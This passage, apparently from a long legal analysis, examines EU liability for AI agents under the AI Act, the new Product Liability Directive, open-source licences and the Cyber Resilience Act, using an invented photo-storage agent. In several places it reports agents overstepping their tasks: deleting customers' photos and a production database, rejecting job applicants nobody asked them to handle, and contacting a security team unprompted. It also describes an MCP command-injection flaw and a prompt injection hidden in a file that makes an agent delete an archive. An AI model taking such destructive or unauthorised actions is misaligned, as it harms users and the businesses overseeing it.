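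Article 25(2) would help the photo company little. The duty to share information falls on whoever first supplied the AI system, and if the framework is a bare library, the company was not supplied with an AI system. The framework's builder would then owe the company no documentation or list of known failures. The company does have the source code, which most customers of a commercial platform do not receive, but it would have to find the weaknesses itself.

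### A task nobody assigned

Article 25(1) assumes that somebody decides to rebrand, modify or repurpose a system, but an agent can end up doing a high-risk task without any such decision. Suppose the photo company tells its office agent to clear the backlog in the HR mailbox, and the agent ranks the applicants it finds there and sends rejections to the lowest-ranked. Agents do go beyond their instructions. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Claude was running a vending machine for Anthropic, it offered to deliver products in person and then tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

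Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system whose intended purpose includes no Annex III use can't be high-risk under that annex. The provider's documents define that purpose, and the agent's later actions don't change it. Strangely, an agent could therefore reject 200 applicants without ever having been a high-risk system.

Two facts might prevent that outcome. If the agent came from a vendor that marketed it for almost any task, it may have been high-risk from the start, with the vendor as provider. If the company built the agent itself, the instructions it gave the agent are evidence of the intended purpose, and a regulator could argue that clearing an HR mailbox includes handling job applications.

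The CERRE paper concludes that the purpose rule is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and calls for guidance on dividing responsibility between the agent's provider and the business in whose environment it acts. The uncertainty should end once the business learns what the agent is doing. If a manager sees the rankings and lets the agent continue, the company has chosen that use.

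A business can also drift into a high-risk use through its own staff. In another of Schnurr's cases, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Its recruiters still rank candidates by hand, but they ask the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills and experience. In the AI Act Service Desk's examples, organising the contents of CVs is exempt and scoring candidates is high-risk. Comparing candidates side by side falls somewhere between the two.

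Schnurr fears that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. A high threshold would let an employer use a general assistant to rank people while avoiding the duties that apply to a purpose-built tool. Until the Commission sets the threshold, an employer can reduce the uncertainty by denying the assistant access to applicants' files or by blocking requests to compare and score applicants.

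## Who pays under the EU's new product liability law?

The photo company's 4,000 customers would need a law on compensation to recover any money, because the AI Act's duties would not bring them any. The EU's main compensation law is now the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, calls it "nothing less than a complete overhaul". The new directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. An injured person must prove a defect, a loss and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

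The new directive's definition of a product includes software, so it covers even a bare library. Such a library may not be an AI system under the AI Act, in which case its builder would have no duties under that act. But a builder who decided that an agent's deletions should need no approval can still be a defendant under the directive.

Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether customers install it or use it over the internet, so the vendor of a hosted agent platform is a manufacturer too. The preamble helps courts interpret the directive's articles but does not bind them. It excludes "the mere source code of software" as information. A builder that ships its framework as readable code might try to rely on this exclusion, but would probably fail, because software is covered for the damage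 it can cause when it runs, and businesses download a framework to run it.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so the rest of this section covers only frameworks that a company supplied commercially.

### From when, and in which countries

The new rules apply to products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, which left products released that day under neither the old law nor the new one, until a correction in May 2026 closed the gap. The old rules still apply to earlier products. Januschewsky (2026) recalls in *Neue Produkthaftung* that lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under those rules.

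An agent that went live in the summer of 2026 therefore stays under the old rules unless someone later modifies it substantially, which makes it a new product. This section assumes the photo company starts its agent in 2027.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing theirs. The table starts from Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey the law firm published late that summer, and adds later news from Germany and Austria. Other countries may have acted since.

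| Stage | Member states |
|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law published or prepared | Austria, Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

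The German parliament passed its law on 8 October, and the government promulgated it on 27 October. Austria's consultation on its draft closed on 12 November, but by 4 December no bill had reached parliament, according to Januschewsky. CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* (2026) notes that Northern Ireland must also adopt the directive by 9 December.

Under settled EU case law, a person cannot enforce an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the injured person may have a claim against the state. So for a while, a customer in Berlin may have a stronger claim than one in Madrid over the same deleted album.

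### Who can claim, and for which losses

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a firm cannot use it to recover money it loses through a defective agent. However, an insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over that person's claim. One representative can also act for many people, which matters when 4,000 customers have each lost a small amount.

Article 6 covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. The table applies these rules to the kinds of losses that agents cause.

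| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A customer's family photographs | Yes | Private data |
| A freelance photographer's pictures for clients | No | Professional data |
| Holiday pictures that a customer also uses to advertise a guest house | Probably not | The preamble excludes data with any professional use |
| The photo company's lost subscriptions | No | Companies cannot claim |
| The contact database that Replit's agent deleted | Probably not | Professional data |
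| A job applicant's lost salary after an unfair rejection | No | Neither financial loss nor discrimination is enough by itself |
| The lost place in a fitness class | No | No injury, damaged property or destroyed data |
| Money that an agent pays to the wrong account | No | Purely financial loss |
| Wages lost while recovering from an injury caused by a defective product | Yes | They follow from a personal injury |

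The new directive covers lost income only if it results from one of the listed kinds of harm. This leaves out much of what can go wrong when a business uses an agent, such as a bad order, a wrong price, a missed sale or a payment to a fraudster. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their banking credentials, and the directive would not help those customers.

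The lost photographs count as damage, but compensation for them may be small. Customers can recover material losses, such as a data recovery firm's fee. Someone who has a free backup has probably suffered no material loss. The sentimental value of the only pictures of a dead parent is a non-material loss, which customers can recover only where national law allows it. The law firm Reed Smith expects these awards to keep varying between countries. The directive drops the old €500 threshold for property damage, so small claims are no longer barred.

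### When is an agent defective?

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts judge this by what the public may expect, not by what the claimant believed. They consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, its ability to learn, its users' particular needs and the effect of other products that people will probably use with it. For a framework, the most important of these is the language model.

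A manufacturer can't easily blame the model for acting unpredictably. Under the law's preamble, a firm that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" is liable for harmful behaviour. That passage concerns products that learn after release, so a defendant could argue that it doesn't apply to a model whose training has finished. But the preamble's reasoning, that people are entitled to expect software to be designed to prevent hazardous behaviour, applies to both kinds of product.

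A manufacturer cannot make an unsafe product safe by adding a warning. A line in the manual telling businesses to check all deletions would count in the builder's favour but would not be decisive, because foreseeable use includes mistakes caused by a lack of concentration. Anthropic's testers caught less as the number of prompts grew, so a claimant could argue that an approval step which interrupts people all day does not provide the safety it appears to.

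A court normally judges a product's defectiveness as of its release date, but if the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, the court uses the date when that control ends. A manufacturer that can still supply updates keeps control. A permissive default that seemed normal in 2024 could therefore be a defect in 2027 if the builder is still updating the framework and safer designs have become standard. The release of a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. A claimant could use Replit's separation of development and production databases to show that the change was feasible, but that would not be enough to win a case about the earlier design.

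Nobody knows yet how strict the courts will be. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that only the first judgments will show when a software fault gives rise to a claim in Germany.

### The maker of the agent and the maker of the framework

Article 8 makes the manufacturer of the finished product liable, even if the defect lies in another firm's component, as long as the manufacturer integrated that component or agreed to its integration. The component's manufacturer is also liable if a defect in the component made the whole product defective. The photo company is the manufacturer of its agent, and the framework builder is the manufacturer of a component. A language model that the agent reaches over the internet probably counts as a component too, as a "related service" that the agent needs to work.

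A platform vendor agrees to the integration of a tool that a customer adds later if it presents the tool as part of its product. Making the connection possible, recommending certain brands or not forbidding others is not enough. In the preamble's example, a manufacturer advertises a smart television as including a video app, but the buyer must download the app from another firm. The manufacturer shares liability for the app. By analogy, a vendor that advertises an agent "with email and payments included" would be liable for a defective payment tool, even if another firm wrote it.

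Many framework builders are outside the EU. For their products, the directive lets claimants also sue the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. If a business downloads a framework directly from a Californian website, there may be no importer or representative. The builder is still liable in principle, but the photo company is much easier to sue.

### "The fault lay in your design"

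Article 11(1)(f) gives the framework builder, as a component maker, its own defence. The builder is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions that the product's manufacturer gave the builder. "Cut storage costs by 20%" doesn't count as such an instruction because it was given to the agent, but the builder can cite it as part of the agent's design.

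The defence matters only if the framework was defective, since otherwise the builder is not liable. The table shows how both tests apply to deletion without approval.

| How the framework arrived | Was it defective? | Does the defence help the builder? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval on; the company switched it off | Probably not | The builder should not need it |
| Approval off; the manual makes this plain | Arguable | Probably, because the company could have added the step when it granted deletion rights |
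| Approval off; the company would have had to read the code to find out | Probably | Doubtful, because the company had no fair chance to design around the gap |
| A setting called "approve all actions" that misses file deletion | Very probably | Unlikely, because the company designed around a protection it had been promised |
| Approval removed at the company's request | Possibly | Yes, because the builder followed instructions |

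No court has applied the directive, so these are predictions from its wording. The invented case fits the second or third row, depending on the manual, and clearer documentation would strengthen the builder's position. The builder would argue that it sold a general tool, and that only the company knew the agent would work on irreplaceable pictures and chose to let it delete them. The company would reply that deletion is hard to undo anywhere, that the builder could easily have made the agent ask first, and that several coding agents come with tighter settings.

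The wording leaves unclear what happens if the framework and the company's design both contributed. Because the builder has to prove the defence, it has a reason to keep dated copies of its manuals and defaults.

Other defences help manufacturers less. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. After the Replit accident, few firms could plausibly use this defence for an agent that deletes live data. Finland does not allow the defence, while Germany keeps it for most products.

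### When a customer's settings make it a manufacturer

A business that buys a finished agent is normally just a user under the directive. It becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) if it substantially modifies the agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Courts look first for a definition of substantial modification in the applicable safety law. If there isn't one, a change counts as substantial only if it meets two conditions. It must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Raising an agent's step limit from 25 to 500 probably fails the first condition, because builders expect customers to raise it, as LangChain's own sample code does. Letting an agent sold for sorting office documents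 delete files from a live customer archive could meet both.

The original manufacturer remains liable for a modification it authorised, because that modification is still within its control. Under the preamble, making it technically possible to connect another component does not by itself count as consent, and a court might apply the same reasoning to a settings menu. A manual that recommends a particular change looks much more like authorisation.

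The customer has a defence if the harm came from a part of the product it did not modify. A business that raised the step cap on a purchased agent could argue that the defect was the missing approval step and that it had not modified that part of the agent. The photo company cannot use this defence because it assembled the whole agent and was its manufacturer from the start.

### What the customers have to prove

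Customers of a storage service can't see its logs, but once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible, Article 9 requires the court to order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents and present them in an understandable form. Trade secrets are not exempt, but the court can restrict who sees them.

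Article 9 lets each side demand evidence only from the other and leaves evidence from outsiders to national law. If the customers sue only the photo company, they cannot use Article 9 to get the framework builder's bug reports. The company cannot use it to find out what the builder knew about its deletion tools either, and would have to rely on its contract or national procedure.

Article 10 also eases the burden of proof. A court presumes that a product was defective in any of three situations:

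- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence it owes;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. Even where no other presumption applies, the court must presume a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The preamble mentions machine learning as a source of such difficulty, and claimants need not explain how the AI system works. They also don't have to replay the run, as AISI and Anthropic did. Reed Smith points out that the Finnish and Swedish drafts set a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's ban on national variations.

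The defendant can rebut all these presumptions, and a replay might be worth doing for that purpose. Missing logs are a problem for both sides. A company can't disclose records it never made, and under the preamble a missing logging function is a reason to presume a defect only if some law required it. The AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but the storage agent was not one.

### How the liable firms share the bill

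If the company and the builder are both liable, Article 12 lets each customer claim the full amount from either. Suppose 4,000 customers each spent €150 trying to recover their pictures, a total of €600,000. They could sue the company, the builder or both, but each could collect the €150 only once.

A firm that pays can seek a contribution from the other under Article 14. The directive leaves each firm's share to national law. If a court divided the loss 70 to 30 between the company and the builder, the company would pay €420,000 and the builder €180,000. If the builder had gone bankrupt, the company would pay the full €600,000.

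Under Article 13, a firm that is liable as a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes an injured customer by showing that the other firm contributed to the harm. Its liability can be reduced only if the customer was also at fault. Once a court has found the framework defective and rejected the builder's defence, the careless mission the company gave the agent affects only how the two firms divide the compensation.

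Small software makers can get further protection if a firm that integrates their software agrees in the contract not to seek a contribution from them. The directive allows this waiver if the software maker was a micro or small enterprise when it released the component, which broadly means fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. A photo company that had signed such a waiver would bear the whole €600,000 if the customers sued it, but the customers could still sue the builder.

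Agreements between the firms over who pays bind only those firms, because Article 15 bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person. A clause in the storage app's terms such as "we accept no responsibility for lost files" therefore has no effect on a claim under the directive. National law cannot cap this liability either. Customers have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the responsible firm. Their right to sue normally ends ten years after the product's release.

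### The deleted photographs, first in the app

Suppose the company sells the agent as an app feature that tidies albums and keeps each customer within their storage plan. One night the agent deletes the pictures belonging to 4,000 people.

The company is the manufacturer of the app, and the agent is part of the app. People may reasonably expect a storage app not to destroy what they store in it. For the customers, an app that empties their albums has obviously malfunctioned, and the court would probably presume a defect. The company could argue that the agent did as it was told and that nothing malfunctioned, but that only describes how the software worked internally. The company would owe compensation to everyone who used their pictures privately, whatever its terms of service say.

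A customer who negligently tapped "approve" might receive less compensation. A court should be slow to find negligence if the approval request was vague or came at the end of a long series of requests.

The framework builder would have to pay as well only if the customers proved, or the court presumed, that the framework itself was defective, and the defence about the company's design failed. If the default was clearly documented, the company would probably bear the loss alone.

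### The same agent, used only in-house

Now suppose that customers never see the agent, which runs on the company's servers with the same mission and deletes the same pictures. Januschewsky, who builds software for his own business, argues that a firm doesn't become a manufacturer merely by using AI internally. He gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters with ChatGPT. He is surely right about her, because she uses a product that another firm developed.

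The photo company connected a framework to a model, added tools and ran the result. Article 4(10)(c) defines manufacturers to include anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use". Under Article 4(9), the first use of a product in a commercial activity counts as putting it into service if nobody has placed it on the market before. The directive does not require the injured person to have used or bought the product. Read literally, these rules make the company strictly liable for an agent it never supplied to anyone else.

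The company's lawyers would answer that the preamble's examples of "putting into service" are lifts, machinery and medical devices, so the legislators were probably not thinking of a script in an IT department. They might add that the company only configured somebody else's product. The literal reading is still stronger than these arguments if the company assembled the agent itself. It is much weaker if the company rented a finished agent on a hosted platform and wrote only the mission. In that case the vendor is the manufacturer, and the company becomes one only if it substantially modifies the agent.

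The customers can also argue that, whoever built the agent, the storage app was defective because it did not keep their pictures safe. The app is software supplied over the internet, and the company controls the systems behind it. But the directive does not cover services as such. If an employee had deleted the archive by mistake, most lawyers would see bad service rather than a defective product, and the company would compare its internal agent to that employee.

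The company would probably also have to pay if it used the agent in-house, though this is less certain than if it sold the agent in its app. The framework builder's position barely changes, because its software is still a component that the company integrated and its defence is the same. In both cases, the business that configured the agent would pay most of the compensation, and many customers would get little more than the cost of trying to recover their files.

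### What remains for national law

The directive does not prevent customers from bringing claims under other laws. They may have a better claim under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, because photographs of people are usually personal data and the GDPR allows compensation for non-material harm. Customers would bring that claim against the photo company, which holds the pictures, and normally not against a framework builder that never handles the data.

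Losses outside the directive depend on contract or on proof of fault under national law. Suppose the same command deleted a parent's family album and a freelance photographer's pictures for clients. The parent can claim under the directive. The photographer can sue the company for breach of the storage contract, but has no contract with the framework builder. To claim against the builder, the photographer would have to prove that it was careless, without the help of the directive's disclosure rules and presumptions.

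Businesses that have only lost money face a further obstacle in some countries. Germany's general negligence rule covers harm to listed interests such as health and property, but not purely financial loss, while French law has no such list. The division of responsibility between builder and business can therefore depend on where the harm occurred.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make such claims easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. For a system that wasn't high-risk, like the storage agent, that presumption would have applied only where the court considered causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission withdrew the proposal in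 2025, while cutting back EU rules to help European firms compete.

### The dispute over bringing it back

The European Parliament argued about the directive's withdrawal on 22 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called it "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

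Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, accused both groups of "screaming for more regulation". She argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had taken a similar view of autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the week before. The dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that Axel Voss, from Kokalari's own political group, was among the members who saw gaps in the law.

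Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation because the AI Act gives injured people no right to sue. Her argument would be stronger if it relied on the new product liability directive, which already covers much of what van Sparrentak calls for in her comparison. Lawmakers can reasonably wait to see how courts use the directive before adding another law.

But waiting will not fill the gaps in the directive's scope. A company testing an agent may be able to argue that it has not yet put a product into service. The volunteers who fended off Mythos 5 lost time, which the directive does not cover as damage. Uuk similarly argued that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments go wrong.

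Reviving the 2022 text would not give its supporters all they want either, because it would not make AI companies liable without fault or require national law to compensate purely financial losses. The freelance photographer might find it easier to prove that the framework builder's carelessness caused the deletion, but would still have to show that shipping deletion tools without an approval step was careless.

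## What does open-source release take off the builder?

The photo company downloaded its framework for free under an open-source licence, a standard text that lets anyone use, change and pass on the software and disclaims nearly all responsibility for it. This protects the builder mainly against businesses that use its code. EU lawmakers have also added exceptions for free software, which protect the builder against regulators and injured people. A builder can lose most of these exceptions by earning money from the framework.

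### What the licences disclaim

LangGraph uses the MIT licence and Codex the Apache licence, two of the most common open-source licences. The MIT text, as reproduced in SPDX's *MIT License*, lets "any person obtaining a copy" use the software free of charge if further copies include the licence notice. The software comes "as is", without any warranty. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (2016), a commentary for programmers, treats this disclaimer separately from the limitation of liability that follows it. A warranty is a promise about quality, so the disclaimer stops the photo company from complaining that the framework was unsuitable for a photo archive. The limitation covers liability for losses, whether the claim is for breach of contract or for a civil wrong such as negligence.

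The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0*, approved in 2004, is more explicit. Its warranty clause, reproduced in StarkWare's *Apache License*, makes users "solely responsible" for deciding whether the software is appropriate for their purpose. The liability clause excludes claims for negligence, computer failure and lost business, even if a contributor knew such damage was possible. It makes an exception where the law requires one, "such as deliberate and grossly negligent acts". That exception would probably not help the photo company, because LangGraph and CrewAI also ship without an approval step, and a builder that follows common practice is rarely grossly negligent.

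Under the Apache clause, no contributor is "liable to You", where "You" means whoever exercises the licence's permissions. That includes the photo company but not its customers, who only stored pictures. The MIT clause doesn't specify whose claims it excludes, so read literally it excludes liability to everyone, but a licence can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. For example, Canon reprints the Apache text in the manual for an office copier, but nobody would think that an employee accepts the licence by making a photocopy.

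A customer can sue the framework builder for negligence as if the open-source licence did not exist, but would still have to prove carelessness. The licence would not affect a claim under the product liability directive either.

The licence matters more after the photo company has paid its customers and wants the builder to contribute. The builder would reply that the company accepted a clause excluding liability under any legal theory. It is unclear whether such a general clause, which doesn't mention contributions, counts as the waiver that the directive allows small software makers to obtain. A small builder that wants this protection should ask for an explicit waiver of contribution.

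### A flaw or a feature

Maintainers also set the limits of their responsibility when they decide which security reports to act on. In 2026 the security firm OX Security criticised the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for tool integrations that Anthropic created in late 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*, one way of connecting a tool starts a program on the user's own machine, and text supplied by a user can reach the command that starts it unchecked. An attacker who controls that text could run their own commands. The standard's reference software works this way, so developers who build on it inherit the exposure by default.

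OX's research led to more than ten published vulnerabilities rated high or critical, in products including LiteLLM, LangFlow and Flowise, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected", which VentureBeat notes is the only word Anthropic put on the record. OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking the input.

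flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, quotes similar replies from other builders:

- LangChain held the application's author responsible for checking input from untrusted sources.
- FastMCP, a library for building MCP tools, did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability, because the specification calls for it.
- Google's Gemini CLI team called it a known issue and planned no fix in the near term.
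- Cursor said that it was by design and that the user has to accept the change to the configuration file.

The post also reports that Anthropic updated its security policy after OX's first report, recommending caution with connections of this kind.

flyingpenguin sees an industry passing its risks to someone else. The maintainers have a better case than that. A tool for starting programs has to start them, and the application's author usually knows better than the framework builder where a piece of text came from. But serious flaws in at least ten products suggest that many authors don't make the checks, and after OX's report the builders can hardly say that they did not expect this. Cursor's answer relies on a click, and most of Anthropic's paid testers clicked to approve a plainly dangerous command.

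Like a licence, a security policy cannot bind outsiders. It could help either side in a lawsuit, because it shows that the builder knew of the danger and warned businesses about it. If the photo framework's policy had said that deletion tools run without approval by design, neither the company nor the builder could claim ignorance.

### Four exceptions in EU law

The AI Act contains two exceptions for free software, and the product liability directive contains one. A fourth is in the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. These include a secure default configuration, so the act is relevant to frameworks' default settings. But it concerns attacks, not agents that misunderstand their task. A missing approval step would matter under this law if, for example, an attacker could hide instructions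 in a file and get the agent to delete an archive.

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the duty to report security problems has applied since 11 September 2026, and the main duties start on 11 December 2027. The guidance, published on 27 July 2026, is not binding.

| Exception | What the builder avoids | When the exception does not apply | What the configuring business still has to do |
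|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(12) | The Act's duties for an AI system released under a free licence | The system is supplied or used as a high-risk system, or falls under the Act's bans or transparency rules | Meet its own duties as provider or deployer |
| AI Act, Article 25(4) | A written agreement to help the provider of a high-risk system | The item is a general-purpose model | Document and test the framework without the builder's help |
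| Product liability directive, Article 2(2) | Strict liability for defects | The builder develops and supplies the software commercially | Compensate injured people for the framework's defects, if it integrated the framework into its own product |
| Cyber Resilience Act | A manufacturer's duties | The builder monetises the software | Check the framework's security, if it sells a product containing it |

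Article 2(12) gives the photo company little help. It exempts AI systems released under a free licence, so it doesn't cover an agent that the company assembles from free parts but doesn't release. It wouldn't cover a hiring agent anyway, because that would be high-risk. The framework builder may not need the exemption, since a library on its own is probably not an AI system.

The Cyber Resilience Act has an intermediate category, the open-source software steward. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* quotes the Act's definition of a steward as an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that systematically supports free software intended for commercial use and keeps the project viable. An individual cannot be a steward. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) says a steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages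 secure development and effective handling of vulnerabilities. Stewards face no administrative fines, according to noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software* puts the fines for manufacturers at up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover.

BCLP considers the definition broad enough to include the Linux Foundation, whose Agentic AI Foundation received MCP from Anthropic in December 2025. If so, the organisation now responsible for the protocol will need a policy on vulnerabilities. That duty doesn't settle whether behaviour the designers call "expected" is a vulnerability.

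The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, complains in *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* (2026) that the Commission did not exempt organisations that provide only incidental support. A company that occasionally helps a framework project may therefore be unsure whether it is a steward.

### When free software becomes commercial

Many framework builders charge nothing for the framework and earn money from related sources, such as a hosted version, support contracts or users' data. Their legal position then depends on what counts as commercial activity, and the three laws use slightly different tests for that.

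Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises the Commission's guidance on the Act. A builder is a manufacturer if it charges for the software, uses it to monetise other products or services, or requires users to hand over personal data for purposes beyond security, compatibility and interoperability. Selling optional support separately does not make the builder a manufacturer, nor does accepting donations that exceed the project's costs, unless those donations are really a price for access. A company that offers a paid edition and a nearly identical free one is the manufacturer of the paid edition and a steward of the free one.

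The guidance is less strict about charging for support than the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, which lists charging more than the actual cost of technical support as a possible sign of commercial activity. Under the preamble, whether an activity is commercial depends on how a builder supplies the software, not how it financed the development. A company could therefore pay fifty engineers to write a framework and still count only as its steward.

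The product liability directive has no such passage about financing. According to its preamble, free software is commercial if the builder supplies it for a price, or for personal data used for more than security, compatibility and interoperability. The preamble does not mention support contracts or hosted services. But it also describes products given away in a sponsoring campaign as having "an economic or business character", and a framework that a company gives away to attract customers for its hosted service looks similar. The builder would answer that Article 2(2) excludes software "developed or supplied" outside a commercial activity, so non-commercial supply is enough. No court has decided whether the exclusion covers such a framework.

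Under recital 103 of the AI Act's preamble, a component loses the open-source exceptions if its supplier monetises it, including through technical support or other related services, except in transactions between microenterprises. If the framework's builder sells support contracts, the photo company could argue that the builder owes it a written agreement under Article 25(4). The article itself contains no such condition, so the builder could reply that a preamble cannot add one.

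The table applies these tests to common ways of funding a framework. The last two columns are predictions from the wording.

| How the builder funds the framework | Cyber Resilience Act, under the Commission's guidance | Product liability directive | AI Act exception for suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers with a donation link | Outside the Act | Excluded | Applies |
| A non-profit foundation that gives the project lasting support | Steward | Normally excluded | Applies |
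| A company that sells optional support | Steward | Uncertain | Probably lost |
| A company with free and paid editions | Manufacturer of the paid edition, steward of the free one | Paid edition covered; free one uncertain | Lost for the paid edition; doubtful for the free one |
| A company that uses the framework to sell its hosted service | Manufacturer if it monetises the service through the framework; otherwise probably steward | Uncertain, with a good argument that it is covered | Probably lost |
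| A company that requires personal data for advertising | Manufacturer | Covered | Lost |

The hosted-service row is the hardest to apply because "through" can mean several things. A framework that works only with a paid account on the builder's servers is a sales channel for that account. One that runs fully on a customer's own machines, and only links to the hosted service in its manual, is much closer to a gift. Most doubtful cases are in between, such as a framework that works on its own but saves its logs to the builder's paid service unless the user changes a setting. The default logging setting could therefore help determine the builder's legal role.

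Data collection raises a similar difficulty. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the data must be personal and users must have to provide it as a condition of using the software. An anonymous count of installations meets neither requirement. Reports that users can switch off probably don't meet the second, but the directive's preamble refers to supplying software "in exchange for" data, and a court might find such an exchange even where a user could have refused. Agents' logs can easily contain personal data, since prompts and file names often include people's names.

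Selling a hosted version doesn't necessarily bring that version under the Cyber Resilience Act. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that software users reach only remotely, such as through a web browser, is not a product under the Act unless it supports the functionality of one. An agent platform used entirely in a browser would normally be outside the Act, even though it is a product under the directive.

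### Two builders of the photo framework

If three volunteers maintain the photo company's framework and accept donations, the directive does not apply to them. Under its preamble, the photo company can still be liable for defects in the volunteers' code, because it is the manufacturer that integrated the framework into a commercial product. In the earlier example, the company would have to pay the whole €600,000 itself. The licence would hinder a claim against the volunteers for carelessness, and they probably couldn't pay anyway.

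Suppose instead that a company wrote the same framework and gives it away to help sell its hosted service. If a court considers the supply commercial and holds the builder liable, the builder's share of the loss would be €180,000 under the 70 to 30 split used earlier, unless the licence blocks the photo company's claim for a contribution. The code and the default could be the same in both cases, so the difference would come entirely from how the builder earns its money.

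If the photo company goes bankrupt, its customers have more to gain from being able to sue the framework's builder too. They could claim the full amount from a commercial builder, if it is liable at all, but could lose their compensation if volunteers built the framework.

If the photo company uses the agent only in-house, it places no product on the market and has no manufacturer's duties under the Cyber Resilience Act. If it sells the agent inside a phone app, it counts as the app's manufacturer and, from December 2027, must exercise due diligence over the free framework. The Act's preamble suggests checking the framework's history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. The company would also have to tell the volunteers about any vulnerability it found, unless they already knew of it, and share its fix where applicable.

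### The argument over the exceptions

The best argument for the exceptions is that volunteers give their work away. Strict liability for a framework with thousands of users could ruin someone who earned nothing from it, and many volunteers would stop publishing. The EU's lawmakers relied on a related public benefit, that openly shared code contributes to research and innovation. The Commission's guidance also protects people who write code for a project but do not control its releases. For example, a programmer who contributed the photo framework's deletion tool would have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the maintainers decided whether to ship it.

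Open-source groups had worried that regulators might treat ordinary free software as commercial. *EU CRA*, a commentary on the compromise text, called those worries justified and said the added clarifications were a considerable improvement. TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act* quotes Mike Milinkovich, director of the Eclipse Foundation, as saying that "the open source community was listened to".

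Supporters also point out that the builder of free software has no control over its use, but the builder of a paid framework that runs on a customer's machines has no more control. Lack of control is a reason for the directive's design defence, which every component maker can use, not for a separate exception for free software.

Critics can object that a well-funded company may use the same licence as three volunteers and get much of the same protection, even though it can hire security staff, test its defaults and buy insurance, and may gain a dominant position by giving the framework away. The rule that a company loses the exceptions once it monetises the software only partly answers this objection. Under the guidance, a company can sell support or a paid edition and still be just a steward of the free version, which may be the one most businesses run.

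Companies do organise themselves around these rules. CrabNebula (2026), the firm behind the app-building framework Tauri, announced on 11 June that its paid cloud service would become free on 19 June and that a foundation would take over the services it runs for Tauri's users. The announcement's headline lists the Cyber Resilience Act among the reasons. Such moves aren't necessarily evasion, since a foundation may look after a project better than a company that needs revenue, but changing who owns the services does not make the code safer.

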